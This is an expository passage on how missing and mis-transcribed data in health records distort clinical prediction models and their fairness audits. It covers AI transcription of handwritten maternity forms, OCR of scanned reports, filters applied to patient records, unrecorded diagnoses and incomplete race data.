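An indicator can also fail after years of working well, for example when a hospital buys its first oxygen meter or doctors start using the model's scores to decide whom to test. Developers can check for such changes by tracking how often each group gets each test, and by comparing predicted with actual outcomes separately for tested and untested patients.

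Early in a visit, a test may also be missing only because no doctor has examined the patient yet. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (2023), a study of sepsis in a busy emergency department, warns that an early warning algorithm could indicate low risk because nobody had ordered the tests. One of the algorithms it considers uses only "bland clinical data", meaning facts available at triage for nearly every patient. An unordered test can't lower this algorithm's risk estimate, because the algorithm makes its prediction before doctors have decided which tests to order.

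## Paper, handwriting and scans turned into data

The records in MIMIC were already digital when researchers received them. Where staff still write records on paper, as in the Kenyan hospitals, AI models that read images directly can now do much of the data entry. Their errors change which values are missing from the data, because the models sometimes omit a value that was written on the page and sometimes fill in one that was left blank.

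### Maternity records in South Africa

South Africa's UBOMI BUHLE Pregnancy Exposure Registry studies how medicines and vaccines taken during pregnancy, especially HIV drugs, affect births. It follows about 15,000 women at 17 antenatal clinics in three provinces from their first visit to delivery. Most of the information comes from the maternity case record, a paper document each woman keeps. Clinic staff type selected details into a database and add information from clinic registers and the national laboratory service.

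Pather, Fouché and colleagues (2026), in *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, tested whether AI models could read the form instead. The form has 194 fields, which include tick boxes, short lists of possible answers, dates, numbers and a few free-text fields. Several members of staff may write on the same form, often in a hurry. It has space for three repeat HIV tests, but recent guidelines can call for up to eight, so careful staff squeeze extra results in wherever they fit. As a result, the forms of the women tested most thoroughly can be the hardest to read.

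Staff also use codes that the form does not explain. In the questions on tobacco, alcohol and other substances, 1 means a user, 2 a former user and 3 a non-user. For syphilis tests, 1 is positive and 2 is negative. "NAD" means the examination found no abnormalities, and a small "o" means "no". Pather and colleagues wrote these conventions into the models' instructions, along with lists of permitted answers. The same instructions could produce errors at a clinic where staff use different codes.

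The researchers first tried 17 models on four made-up forms, then tested nine of them on 49 real forms without details identifying the patient or clinic. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the correct transcription, ignoring capitalization and spacing. The table gives median scores for six of the nine models. The last column gives the number of entries in fields that were blank in the correct transcription.

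| Model | All fields correct | Filled fields correct | Filled fields correct, investigations section | Blank fields given an invented value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 78% | 53% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 76% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 84% | 73% | 56% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 74% | 55% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 64% | 33% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 51% | 30% | 23% |

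The two best models got 85% of all fields right, but only 76% to 78% of the filled-in ones. These figures imply that about half the fields were blank. A typical form would therefore have about 22 wrong or missing entries among its filled-in fields, plus six to eight invented ones. The models did worst on the investigations section, which holds test results such as those for HIV and syphilis.

Exact matching makes some errors look worse than they are. It counts a full stop in place of a decimal comma, or a missing degree sign, as wrong. No model's answer ever exactly matched the free-text "other" field under investigations, although many were close in meaning.

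The ranking of the models is also uncertain, since there were only 49 forms and many sections were nearly empty. GPT-5.4 scored a median of 100% on the counselling section, which contains only dates, but it scored 0% on at least a sixth of the forms. When staff have written only one date in that section, the score can only be 0% or 100%.

The invented values were concentrated in the fields for how staff had estimated the due date, family history of diabetes or tuberculosis, and HIV status at the first visit. Averaged over seven models, 96% to 100% of the blanks in these fields were wrongly given a value. Pather and colleagues suggest that the models misread the printed layout of the due-date boxes as a mark.

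The instructions may be partly responsible, because they required the models to write "0" for an empty box in the due-date and family history fields. If the correct transcription left such a field blank, a model that followed the instruction would count as having invented a value. A handful of these boxes could account for much of the 6% to 8%. Even if the "0" is only a coding convention, it is a problem because it turns a blank family history into a "no", as the American referral software does.

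None of the models flagged fields they could not read. They left the field blank, gave a plausible alternative or made up a value, and nothing in the output distinguished these guesses from good readings. The lists of permitted answers did not include "unreadable".

People also make mistakes with records like these. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies published between 1978 and 2008. The error rate was 0.29% for data typed in once and 6.6% for finding and extracting values from medical records, which is closer to what the registry's staff do. Pather and colleagues do not report the staff's error rate, so it is unclear how much less accurate the models are than the staff.

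Nobody appears to have published results for newer models on this form. They would probably do better, judging by the gains from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro within the benchmark. Accuracy on filled fields rose from 74% to 78%, and the share of blank fields for which the model invented a value fell from 14% to 8%.

### A value lost, misread or invented

Optical character recognition (OCR) can go wrong in three ways, each with a different effect on the missing data in a later model's input. Suppose a midwife wrote down a high blood pressure of 145 for one woman and did not measure another's.

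| Fault | On the form | In the dataset | What a missing-value indicator shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value lost | 145 | Blank | Not recorded |
| Value misread | 145 | 115 | Recorded |
| Value invented | Blank | 115 | Recorded |

When software fails to read a test result from a paper record, the blank it leaves looks the same as a test that was never done. In a hypothetical example, doctors test 400 of 1,000 patients, and 20% of the tested patients and 5% of the untested ones are ill. A model trained on typed records of these patients learns that a blank means a 5% risk. Another clinic has the same kind of patients but keeps paper records, and the software that reads them loses a quarter of the results. That clinic's data have 700 blanks instead of 600, and 50 of the 700 patients with blanks (7.1%) are ill. The 100 patients whose results were lost have a 20% risk, but the model assigns them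 a risk of 5%.

Data lost in reading handwriting are unlikely to be lost at random. *Comparative evaluation of handwriting recognition by large language models (LLMs)*, a study of handwritten medication lists, reports that models read handwriting best when people also find it legible. If staff write less clearly when a patient is very ill, the gaps will depend on the patient's condition, making the data "missing not at random" even if staff measured every patient.

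A count of missing fields will not reveal a misread value. In *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models*, Wiest, Wolf and colleagues (2025) found examples in scanned cancer reports. OCR software turned "I/IV", a count of cancerous lymph nodes in Roman numerals, into "1/9", and the language model that processed the text then copied the wrong number.

Software may also replace unclear writing with something familiar, which can make an unusual patient look typical. Abdullah and Mamun (2026), in *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions*, trained a program to read handwritten prescriptions from Bangladesh. It accepted a wrong drug for 7.6% of words whose brand name had appeared in its training data, compared with 1.8% of other words. The maternity benchmark shows a related weakness with rare answers. On fields with a fixed list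 of options, Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 score (which combines missed answers and false ones) was 0.91 when common answers counted for more, but 0.66 when every possible answer counted equally.

When software invents a value for a blank field, the record no longer shows that the value was missing. Imputation fills only blank fields, so it leaves the invented value in place, and a missingness indicator wrongly marks the measurement as taken. If the software tends to enter normal values, untested patients will appear to have been tested and found healthy.

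### Why emptier forms get higher scores

Overall accuracy can be misleading when clinics differ in how much of a form they fill in. Suppose the same software reads forms from two clinics. At both, it leaves 94% of blank fields blank and reads 76% of filled fields correctly, which are GPT-5.4's scores on the maternity forms. At one clinic 70% of the fields are blank, and at the other 30% are.

| Per 1,000 fields | Clinic that writes less | Clinic that writes more |
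|---|---|---|
| Blank on paper | 700 | 300 |
| Correctly left blank | 658 | 282 |
| Given an invented value | 42 | 18 |
| Filled on paper | 300 | 700 |
| Read correctly | 228 | 532 |
| Read wrongly | 72 | 168 |
| Overall accuracy | 89% | 81% |
| Invented share of all entries in the dataset | 12% | 2.5% |

The clinic that writes less appears better digitised, although the software is no better at reading its forms. Its data are in fact less reliable. One entry in eight is invented, compared with one in 40 at the other clinic. (The last row assumes that every wrongly read field still gets some value. If some come out blank, the invented share is slightly higher at both clinics.)

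A program that always returned an empty form would score 70% at the first clinic and 30% at the second. Something similar happened in the maternity benchmark, where a small model called Qwen 2 had a median score of 0% on filled fields in the four made-up forms but still reached 43% overall.

The published results do not show whether the 17 South African clinics differ in this way, because the test forms did not identify the clinic. To check, the registry would need to report accuracy on blank and filled fields separately for each clinic.

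*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tests models on handwritten Indian prescriptions. Two people labelled each field as clear, partly legible, blurred or not visible. The test counts a value entered for a field that is not visible as fabricated, and a blurred field left blank as a miss, because a person was able to read it. It also ranks fabrications by the harm they could do, with a made-up drug at the top and a made-up clinic detail at the bottom. The test has four separate sets of measures, and no model was best on all of them.

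### Scanned, faxed and photographed reports

Hospitals with digital records still receive many documents as images, such as faxes from other clinics and reports from outside laboratories. Hsu, Malagaris and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based NLP data pipeline for EHR-scanned document information extraction*, built software to find two numbers in scanned sleep studies at the University of Texas Medical Branch. One was how often the patient's breathing stopped or became shallow per hour, and the other was the lowest oxygen level. The software works in five steps:

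1. Convert the page to shades of grey, remove specks and increase the contrast.
2. Use an OCR program to find the words, match the shapes to characters and note where each word is on the page.
3. Pick out every number, along with the ten words on either side.
4. Use a language model to estimate whether each number is the breathing figure, the oxygen level or something else.
5. For each of the two measurements, keep the number with the highest probability.

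The software found the right breathing figure in 94.8% of 286 test reports (15 errors) and the right oxygen level in 91.6% (24 errors). Many failures involved tables, because the software captures the words beside a number but not the column heading above it. It would probably make more errors on reports from laboratories that present results in tables, but the study does not compare laboratories.

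Hsu and colleagues excluded the 35 reports that lacked a complete record of both values, so their results also do not show what happens when a value is absent. Step 5 always chooses a number if there is one on the page, so a report without an oxygen level would get some other number in its place.

Photographs are harder to read than scans. In *Compact Multimodal Language Models as Robust OCR Alternatives*, Neveditsin, Lingras and colleagues (2025) collected 340 phone photographs of printed pregnancy ultrasound reports from India, where clinicians take such pictures to add a report to the hospital's system or send it to the patient. The researchers transcribed 60 of the reports by hand and used them to test eight systems. The table shows four of these: Tesseract, a long-established OCR program; docTR, a newer one; and two small language models that can read images.

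| System | Character error rate | Numbers copied correctly | Time per page | Graphics memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 18.9% | 76% | 0.6 seconds | None |
| docTR | 10.8% | 88% | 0.8 seconds | 1 GB |
| InternVL-3.5-4B | 4.0% | 93% | 11 seconds | 17 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 VL | 3.1% | 95% | 55 seconds | 18 GB |

Blur and shadows made Tesseract noticeably worse, and tilted pages did the same to docTR. The language models were much less sensitive to such faults, but they sometimes transcribed text from another document visible in the background. If that document belonged to another patient, the wrong person's results could fill a gap in the record.

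The more accurate systems also need a powerful graphics card. A clinic that cannot afford one, and cannot send its patients' records to an outside service, may have to use software that gets a quarter of the numbers wrong. This could add to the gaps already found in poorly equipped clinics.

Reading errors may do less harm in long notes, which often mention the same illness several times. Koo (2026), in *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes*, imitated OCR errors in the notes of 8,000 patients from MIMIC-IV by swapping similar characters, such as "1" and "l". Two language models then predicted each patient's diagnoses at the next visit. Gemini 2.0 Flash's ten guesses included an average of 47.9% of the true diagnoses with clean notes and 48.1% with the altered notes. GPT-4o-mini's results also barely changed. A reading error can do more harm on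 a maternity form, which may contain a woman's blood pressure only once.

Koo's figures do not support the conclusion that damaged text makes predictions less stable for minority patients. The confidence interval was about five times as wide for Asian patients as for White patients, as would be expected with 240 Asian patients and 5,742 White patients. It was about as wide with clean notes as with altered ones. The experiment also damaged everyone's notes to the same degree, so it provides little evidence about what happens when some patients' documents are harder to read than others'.

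### Whose records arrive as images

One group is patients who move between health systems. *Salience of Medical Concepts of Inside Clinical Texts and Outside Medical Records* (Moon, Liu and colleagues, 2019) studied 294 people referred to heart specialists at the Mayo Clinic. Their previous clinics had faxed an average of 41 pages per patient. Only 11% of the medical terms that software found in the faxes also appeared in Mayo's own notes from the first three months. Many of the other terms may have been irrelevant, but a model that used only Mayo's notes would have missed any that mattered. People referred to a famous hospital are not necessarily poor, so faxed records are not in themselves a sign of disadvantage.

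Some patients attend clinics that have no digital records at all. At the Bangladeshi health centre that Abdullah and Mamun describe, outpatients have no lasting record of any kind. The clinic gives them a new number every day, so nothing links one visit to the next. A photograph of the prescription would be the first digital record of their care.

If software reads these patients' documents less accurately, their data will have more errors and gaps than other people's. Almost nobody has measured this, and no published study appears to compare OCR errors in health records by patients' language or neighbourhood. The Indian ultrasound reports contain local phrases such as "liquor is adequate", meaning enough fluid around the baby. Neveditsin and colleagues suggest that these phrases could confuse models trained mostly on Western text, but had no reports in another style for comparison.

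The best evidence on differences between hospitals comes from the Kenyan network. Tuti, Okech and colleagues (2026), in *Using a novel hybrid AI-based paper-to-digital pipeline*, worked with staff in eight newborn units to redesign three paper forms so that a computer could read them more easily. They trained software on scans from seven hospitals and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until they had tested it on every hospital.

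On average, the software detected 99.0% of ticked boxes and read 95.7% of handwritten entries exactly right. The handwriting figure is much higher than the 78% for the South African forms, but the task was easier because the researchers had designed the forms for the purpose and trained the software on them.

The reported variation between hospitals suggests, as a rough estimate, that the software would read between 91% and 98% of handwritten entries correctly in most of them. The error rate could therefore be about four times as high in one hospital as in another. By the same estimate, the software would miss between 0.4% and 2.3% of tick boxes. The eight hospitals had the largest newborn units in the network, and smaller hospitals might differ more.

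These figures leave out the scans that were too poor to use, which made up 29% of the total (5,004 of 17,074). Most of the rejected scans were of discharge summaries, which hospitals made as carbon copies that even people could barely read. The researchers rejected 4,200 scans of the hospitals' 5,245 discharge summaries, or about four in five. Little or no data was lost in this study because clerks had also typed it in by hand. A hospital that relied on scans alone could lose the diagnosis or outcome, the labels a prediction model needs, for most of its babies.

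OCR probably works less well for some clinics than for others, and the Kenyan results support this. It is still unclear whether it works less well for poorer patients or for speakers of particular languages.

### Flags, double reading and separate codes

Software that reads documents can calculate a confidence score for each value and send low-scoring values to a person to check. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model (2026)* describes an example from outside medicine, a system that skips full review only for pages on which every field has a confidence of at least 99%. Of the 2,702 pages that passed, 19 (0.7%) contained an error. But in a second task, involving the owners' details, only 0.6% of pages reached the threshold, so people had to review nearly all of them.

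The Bangladeshi prescription app accepts a drug if its confidence is at least 99.5%, asks the doctor to confirm it if the confidence is between 90% and 99.5%, and otherwise leaves the doctor to read the line. In a test on 89 lines whose drug was in its dictionary, the app accepted the right drug for 36% and a wrong one for 2.2% (two lines). When one of the developers then played the doctor in a simulated clinic, 62% of the medicine lines still needed a manual check. Asking for confirmation did not prevent every error. The developer once approved a muscle relaxant when the prescription was for a painkiller.

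Flags can also turn misread values into missing ones. The app stores only the drugs that it has accepted or the doctor has confirmed. Abdullah and Mamun point out that a returning patient's history will therefore lack the drugs that the software could not read. If a busy clinic has nobody to check the flagged values, its data will contain fewer errors but more gaps, especially for patients with the least legible prescriptions.

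In double reading, an older method, two people type in the same data independently. In the studies that Garza and colleagues pooled, this was associated with an error rate of 0.14%, about half the rate for a single typist. Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, had two AI models read the same scanned dementia screening tests in Texas. The system accepted a page if both models agreed on everything and otherwise sent it to a person. Accuracy rose from 88% with one model to 97.5%, and manual work fell by 63.8% compared with checking every page.

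Agreement is weaker evidence if the two readers tend to make the same mistakes. Both models in the Texas study came from OpenAI. If two models enter "0" for the same empty box, they agree, and nobody looks at the page. A clinic can guard against this by having a person check a random sample of the accepted pages, including the blank fields.

The simplest remedy is to store "blank on the form" and "unreadable" as separate codes, with a third for a missing page. Suppose a clinic's dataset lacks a blood pressure for 400 of 1,000 women, with 300 fields coded as blank and 100 as unreadable. Someone can look at the 100 unreadable entries again or ask for a better scan. For the other 300 women, the clinic has to find out whether staff took a reading and did not write it down, or never took one. A developer could also base the missing-value indicator only on fields that were blank on paper, so bad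 handwriting would not count as a decision not to measure.

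## Audits that run on incomplete records

Missing data can distort an audit of a model as well as the model itself. If an auditor leaves out patients with incomplete records, counts people with undiagnosed disease as healthy, or relies on wrong ethnicity data for some patients, a model can pass the audit and still work badly for part of the population.

### Patients the audit leaves out

Researchers often filter their data first, for example by removing patients who have no recorded diagnosis or less than a year of visits. They have good reason to do this, since the lack of a diabetes diagnosis in a record with a single visit is weak evidence that the patient doesn't have diabetes. But a hospital that adopts the model will use it on everyone, including patients like those removed.

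In an invented example, two groups each include 100 people with a disease. In the first group, 80 have full records and 20 have thin ones, while the second is split 50/50. In both groups, the model finds 80% of the cases with full records and 50% of those with thin records. An audit that excludes thin records would show a sensitivity of 80% for both groups, but across all the cases, the model finds 74% in the first group and 65% in the second.

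In *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues (2025) tried 19 common filters on the records of nearly 12 million people. They applied each filter separately to four datasets: two American hospital systems, UK Biobank and All of Us. The table shows the share of people left after each of four filters.

| Filter | Cedars-Sinai, Los Angeles | Columbia, New York | UK Biobank | All of Us |
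|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one diagnosis | 41% | 72% | 93% | 89% |
| An address or postal code | 45% | 57% | 30% | 100% |
| At least one year of records | 43% | 57% | 44% | 1% |
| At least six years of records | 18% | 44% | 43% | 1% |

Some of these figures probably reflect how a database stores dates. The figure of 1% for All of Us participants with a year of records is hard to believe, because 89% have a diagnosis and Zink and colleagues found enough data there to predict diabetes from two years of history. A filter can therefore remove people because of a quirk in the database, and a researcher who doesn't check may not notice.

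At Cedars-Sinai, 16 of the 19 filters removed a significantly larger share of Black patients than of White patients. At Columbia, 18 of the filters affected American Indian and Alaska Native patients the most. These counts do not show how large the differences were. Cedars-Sinai had 373,130 Black patients, so even a difference under one percentage point would be statistically significant. Six of the 19 filters also select an age range, such as 65 and over, so differences in age may explain part of the pattern.

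In both hospital systems, the filters removed people of unknown race more than any other group. These people made up 36% of patients at Cedars-Sinai and 60% at Columbia. An audit by race would leave them out even without the filters.

Acitores Cortina and colleagues did not test how the filters affect a model. They recommend that researchers report the size of each racial and ethnic group before and after filtering, which would at least show readers who is missing.

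A stricter filter keeps only patients who seem to get most of their care from one health system. Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, studied this filter in two Massachusetts hospital networks. The patients were aged 65 or over, had a condition such as high blood pressure or diabetes, and had Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. An algorithm estimated how much of each patient's care the network's records captured, using signs such as routine check-ups, screening tests and repeated visits to the same doctor. The researchers classed the top 20% of patients as having high continuity.

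Kar and colleagues suggest selecting high-continuity patients when researchers can't link the records to insurance claims. This would give a model better data to learn from, but it would exclude the four in five patients for whom predictions were worst. The AUC for predicting heart attacks and strokes in the next year was 0.66 for patients with low continuity and 0.80 for those with high continuity. People with poor access to care tend to have fewer check-ups and screening tests, so this filter would probably exclude a larger share of these people.

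### Filters that change the task

Filtering can also change how difficult a prediction task is. Subedar, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, applied 11 filters to intensive care records, mainly from MIMIC-III. After each one, they trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital and another to predict which would spend more than three days in intensive care. Both models used hourly values for seven vital signs over the first 24 hours, or 168 values per patient.

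Some of the filters removed only impossible values, such as a heart rate of 9,999,999 beats per minute. Deleting 507 of about 1.16 million heart rate readings lowered the average from 98.6 to 90 and left the median at 86. Removing such values seems harmless because the patients stay in the data.

Other filters removed whole patients. One excluded anyone with at least 10% of their 168 values missing or zero. After this filter, the average vital signs of patients who died and those who survived were further apart, which should make the two groups easier to distinguish. Subedar and colleagues report that the model's scores improved, but elsewhere in the paper they state that filters of this kind made predictions of death much worse, so the direction of the effect is unclear. They are still right that if two teams filter the same dataset differently, a difference in their results may come from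 the filters rather than the models.

The paper does not compare patient groups, but temperature readings in MIMIC-III suggest how the 10% rule could affect them differently. Shi and colleagues found 11.7 readings in the first 24 hours for White patients and 9.7 for Black patients. Even if no two readings fell in the same hour, about 12 hourly temperatures would be missing for a typical White patient and 14 for a typical Black patient. The rule allows 16 missing values across all seven vital signs, so the White patient could lack about four more values without being removed, and the Black patient only about two. This estimate is rough because Shi's figures cover only patients with an arterial line.

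A developer can avoid some of this harm by filtering the training data but not the test data. The audit would then include everyone who might get a score in practice, with separate results for the patients the filter would have removed. But sparse records often lack diagnoses too, so some of those patients' labels will be wrong.

### Cases that nobody recorded

If an auditor uses labels that count untested patients as healthy, the audit measures how well the model's predictions match the medical record, which may miss more illness in one group than in another.

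In an invented example, groups A and B each include 100 people with a disease. Clinicians have diagnosed 90 of them in group A and 60 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded cases | 90 | 60 |
| Recorded cases that the model flags | 72 | 48 |
| Unrecorded cases that the model flags | 4 | 12 |
| Sensitivity according to the audit | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 76% | 60% |

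The auditor counts only recorded cases, of which the model finds 72 of 90 in group A and 48 of 60 in group B. Both rates are 80%, so the auditor concludes that the model works equally well for both groups. But 100 people in each group have the disease, and the model finds 76 of them in group A and 60 in group B.

The true sensitivity depends on three quantities:

true sensitivity = r × s + (1 − r) × u

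Here r is the share of cases that the record contains, s is the model's sensitivity for those cases, and u is its sensitivity for the unrecorded ones. For group B, this gives 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. The audit is correct only if the record is complete or if the model finds unrecorded cases as often as recorded ones. The second is unlikely, because patients who rarely see a doctor are less likely to be diagnosed and also have less data for the model to use.

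Most of the gap in this example comes from the number of unrecorded cases. If the model flagged 40% of the unrecorded cases in group B, as it does in group A, the true sensitivity in group B would still be only 64%.

Other measures can mislead too. Suppose each group also has 900 people without the disease, and the model wrongly flags 90 of them in each group. The auditor counts flags on unrecorded cases as false alarms too, and finds a balanced accuracy of 85% for both groups. The true figures are 83% for group A and 75% for group B. The audit also makes the flags in group B look less reliable than they are, because 32% of the people flagged there have a recorded diagnosis but 40% have the disease. A hospital might respond by flagging fewer people in group B, although the model already misses more cases there.

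Kar and colleagues measured an effect of this kind. Medicare pays for care at many hospitals, so its claims include events missing from one network's records. Among low-continuity patients, the network's records contained only 21% to 28% of non-fatal heart attacks, strokes and major bleeds, compared with 55% to 66% among high-continuity patients. The researchers tested their models first by counting only the events in the network's own records, then by adding those in the claims.

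| Outcome | AUC, low continuity, records only | Same, with claims | AUC, high continuity, records only | Same, with claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or stroke | 0.750 | 0.659 | 0.835 | 0.802 |
| Major bleeding | 0.662 | 0.567 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| Death | 0.744 | 0.743 | 0.848 | 0.849 |

With records alone, the models seemed better at predicting non-fatal events than they were, especially for low-continuity patients. For heart attacks and strokes, the performance gap between these patients and the others was 0.085 with records alone and 0.143 with claims added. An audit without claims would therefore have missed about 40% of the gap, and the result for bleeding is similar. Adding claims made almost no difference for death, which the records captured much better. This supports the idea that missing events made the models look better than they were.

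The AUC was probably too high because frequent users of a network have more information in its records and also more of their later events recorded there. A model can then raise its AUC by recognising frequent visitors. The claims are also an imperfect standard. With claims included, 27% of the low-continuity patients in the test network had a heart attack or stroke recorded within a year, which seems too many to be new events, so some of the codes may refer to earlier ones.

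An auditor without claims data can test a sample of patients. In group B of the invented example, the model flagged 102 people who have no recorded diagnosis. Testing all of them would reveal the 12 unrecorded cases that the model found. Another 838 people have neither a flag nor a diagnosis, and a random sample of 200 would include about seven of the 28 unrecorded cases that the model missed. With so few cases, the auditor could only place the true sensitivity between about 45% and 71%, but that range still excludes the audit's figure of 80%. Asking patients would be cheaper, but they can't report illness they don't know about.

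### Race and ethnicity recorded too late

An auditor can compare groups only after finding out who belongs to each. In *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied*, Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025) studied how long this takes, using records from more than 1,000 American family practices for 5.3 million adults whose race or ethnicity eventually appeared in the data. This information arrived late for 73% of them, and at least 60 days late for more than half. The dates show when it reached a national registry, so some of the delay may have occurred after the clinic recorded it. An outside auditor using the registry would face the same wait.

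The researchers tested the effect of late race entries by repeating an audit of early 2018 with the race data available at different times. The audit covered 1.78 million patients and compared racial groups on six measures, such as how many people had a diagnosis of high blood pressure. When the quarter ended, race was available for only 59% of these patients. The health information was the same in every version, so any change in the results came from the late race entries.

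The early audit underestimated most rates. For example, its figures for haemoglobin A1c testing were 3.6 to 5.6 percentage points too low, depending on the group. The errors were in the same direction for every group, so they partly cancelled out in comparisons, and the average error in the difference between two groups was 1.3 points. The errors cancelled less for electrocardiograms. The early rate was 4.9 points too low for White patients and 1.1 points too low for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, so the gap between them changed by almost 4 points.

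Smaller audits can have larger errors. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in rates of high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients. Three years later, the data for the same quarter showed a gap of more than 5 percentage points. When the researchers calculated rates for each practice separately, 13% of the early figures were wrong by more than 10 points. Gosciak and colleagues warn that delays could also give a clinic a more favourable result, whether or not the clinic intended it.

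These comparisons concern diagnoses and tests, not the accuracy of an AI model. The delay could affect an audit of a model in the same way, since the auditor would have to leave out everyone whose race was not yet available. But nobody has measured this effect, which Gosciak and colleagues list as a question for future research.

Patients with late entries were on average older and less healthy, had more visits, and were slightly more likely to be White. Practices whose record software also handles billing and administration had fewer delays, perhaps because the software prompts staff to ask for these details. Patients' reluctance to answer seems to explain little of the delay.

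### Missing and conflicting entries

Ouyang and colleagues linked the same family practice registry to census data, which let them see whose race or ethnicity was missing from the health record. It was missing for 19.3% of the 5.86 million patients. The share was 17.7% for people whom the census listed as White, 35.2% for Asian people and 39.1% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. With the health records alone, a researcher could see the overall figure but not the differences between groups.

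Patients whose race was never recorded seem to have been healthier than others. Among White people with no race in their health record, 7.1% had a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, compared with 11.5% of all White people in the study. Gosciak and colleagues found that patients whose race was recorded late were sicker than others. Both can be true because frequent visits give staff more chances to ask about race, while someone who visits once may leave without having it recorded. An early audit may therefore exclude many sicker patients, while a later one may exclude mainly patients who are healthier or whose illness hasn't been diagnosed.

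Another 378,060 patients, 8.0% of the 4.7 million with an entry in both sources, had conflicting entries. Clinics recorded two-thirds of them as White, but the census recorded only 15% as White and most of the rest as Hispanic or multiracial. The design of clinic forms probably explains many of these conflicts. About 125,000 patients had one race in their health record and several in the census, and 86% of them came from large practices that had not recorded any patient as multiracial. Those practices may have had no way to enter more than one race.

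The conflicts and missing entries together changed the measured differences in disease. When patients were classified by the clinics' entries, 13.7% of Pacific Islander patients had type 2 diabetes, 1.4 percentage points more than White patients. With the census entries, 17.0% did, a difference of 5.5 points. Only the second difference was statistically significant. Among people whom both sources listed as Pacific Islander, more than 20% had diabetes.

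The published counts imply that the clinics listed about 12,700 patients as Pacific Islander and that census records matched that label for only about 2,300 of them, or 18%. Some of the others may have given the Census Bureau more than one race. Even so, an audit that used the clinics' labels to check a model's performance for Pacific Islander patients would mostly measure its performance for other people. Suppose the model's true sensitivity is 60% for Pacific Islander patients and 80% for everyone else. If only 18% of the cases labeled Pacific Islander are labeled correctly, the audit would find a sensitivity of about 76% for that group, and a gap of 4 points instead of 20.

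Census entries can also be wrong. Among 270,230 people who appeared in both the 2020 census and a Census Bureau survey from 2019 to 2022, 5.1% had different entries in the two. One person often answers for a whole household, and people may describe themselves differently at different times. Ouyang and colleagues therefore suggest checking whether a result holds with both sources rather than treating either as the truth.

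### Guessing ethnicity from a name and address

When race is missing, analysts often estimate it from a patient's surname and neighbourhood. The method uses Bayes' rule:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

The first term on the right comes from a national table of surnames. The second is the share of a group's members nationwide who live in the patient's neighbourhood. The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 100%. Some versions include the first name as a third term.

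Here is an example with invented figures for one patient.

| Group | People with this surname | Group members living in this neighbourhood | Product | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 40% | 2 per 100,000 | 0.8 | 29% |
| White | 40% | 1 per 100,000 | 0.4 | 14% |
| Black | 20% | 8 per 100,000 | 1.6 | 57% |

Based on the surname alone, the patient is probably not Black, but adding the neighbourhood makes Black the most likely category. Analysts usually keep all three probabilities, so in a calculation of diabetes rates this patient would count as 0.57 of a Black patient, 0.29 of an Asian patient and 0.14 of a White patient.

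The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. The assumption fails if, for example, Asian families with a particular surname tend to live near each other. The method can also mislead when a person takes a spouse's surname or lives where few others from their group do.

Splitting each patient between groups by probability can also make differences between the groups look smaller. Suppose a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of another, the groups are equally large, and the method gives each patient an 80% probability of belonging to the correct group. If the errors in group assignment are unrelated to the disease, the estimated rates will be 26% and 14%, a gap of 12 points instead of the true 20.

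Gosciak and colleagues tested the version with first names on their early data. It identified Hispanic patients well (AUC 0.94) but American Indian and Alaska Native patients much less well (AUC 0.68). It reduced the average error in the groups' rates for all six health measures, though sometimes only slightly. It significantly reduced the error in the gaps between groups for only three of the six, and it often overestimated rates for minority groups. It is therefore a weak substitute for asking patients, at least for comparing groups.

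The categories cause further problems. Ouyang and colleagues note that the widely used surname table from the 2010 census combines Asian people with Pacific Islanders. An auditor who relies on it can't separate the two groups and would miss the high diabetes rate among Pacific Islanders. Ouyang and colleagues do think the method can help find faulty forms. If a fifth of a clinic's patients appear to be Hispanic from their surnames but its records list none, the clinic's form probably lacks that option.

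Where the law allows it, linking individuals to census data is more accurate. A study of Medicaid records found that linking could reduce the share missing race or ethnicity by nearly 63%, according to TechTarget. Both methods depend on census data about race, which will gradually become outdated if the census stops collecting it, as the proposed federal rule would require.

### An audit workflow and its results

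*Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care* (Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An, August 2026) describes a workflow that combines several checks and corrections. It is meant to look for under-represented groups, inputs that act as proxies for race or income, faulty or missing data, and changes over time, and to apply a correction where it finds a problem.

The main test used records of people with diabetes at 130 American hospitals to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. The test set contained 20,203 hospital stays, 11% of which led to a readmission. The researchers compared an ordinary random forest, which filled gaps with the median or the most common value, with a second one that added missing-value indicators and gave extra weight to patients from under-represented racial groups. Neither model used race as an input.

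| Measure | Ordinary model | Model with the corrections | Better or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.648 | 0.640 | Slightly worse |
| Difference between the highest and lowest share of patients flagged, by race | 21 points | 12 points | Better |
| Lowest sensitivity of any racial group, as a share of the highest | 44% | 29% | Worse |
| Brier score (average squared error of the predicted risk) | 0.231 | 0.213 | Better |

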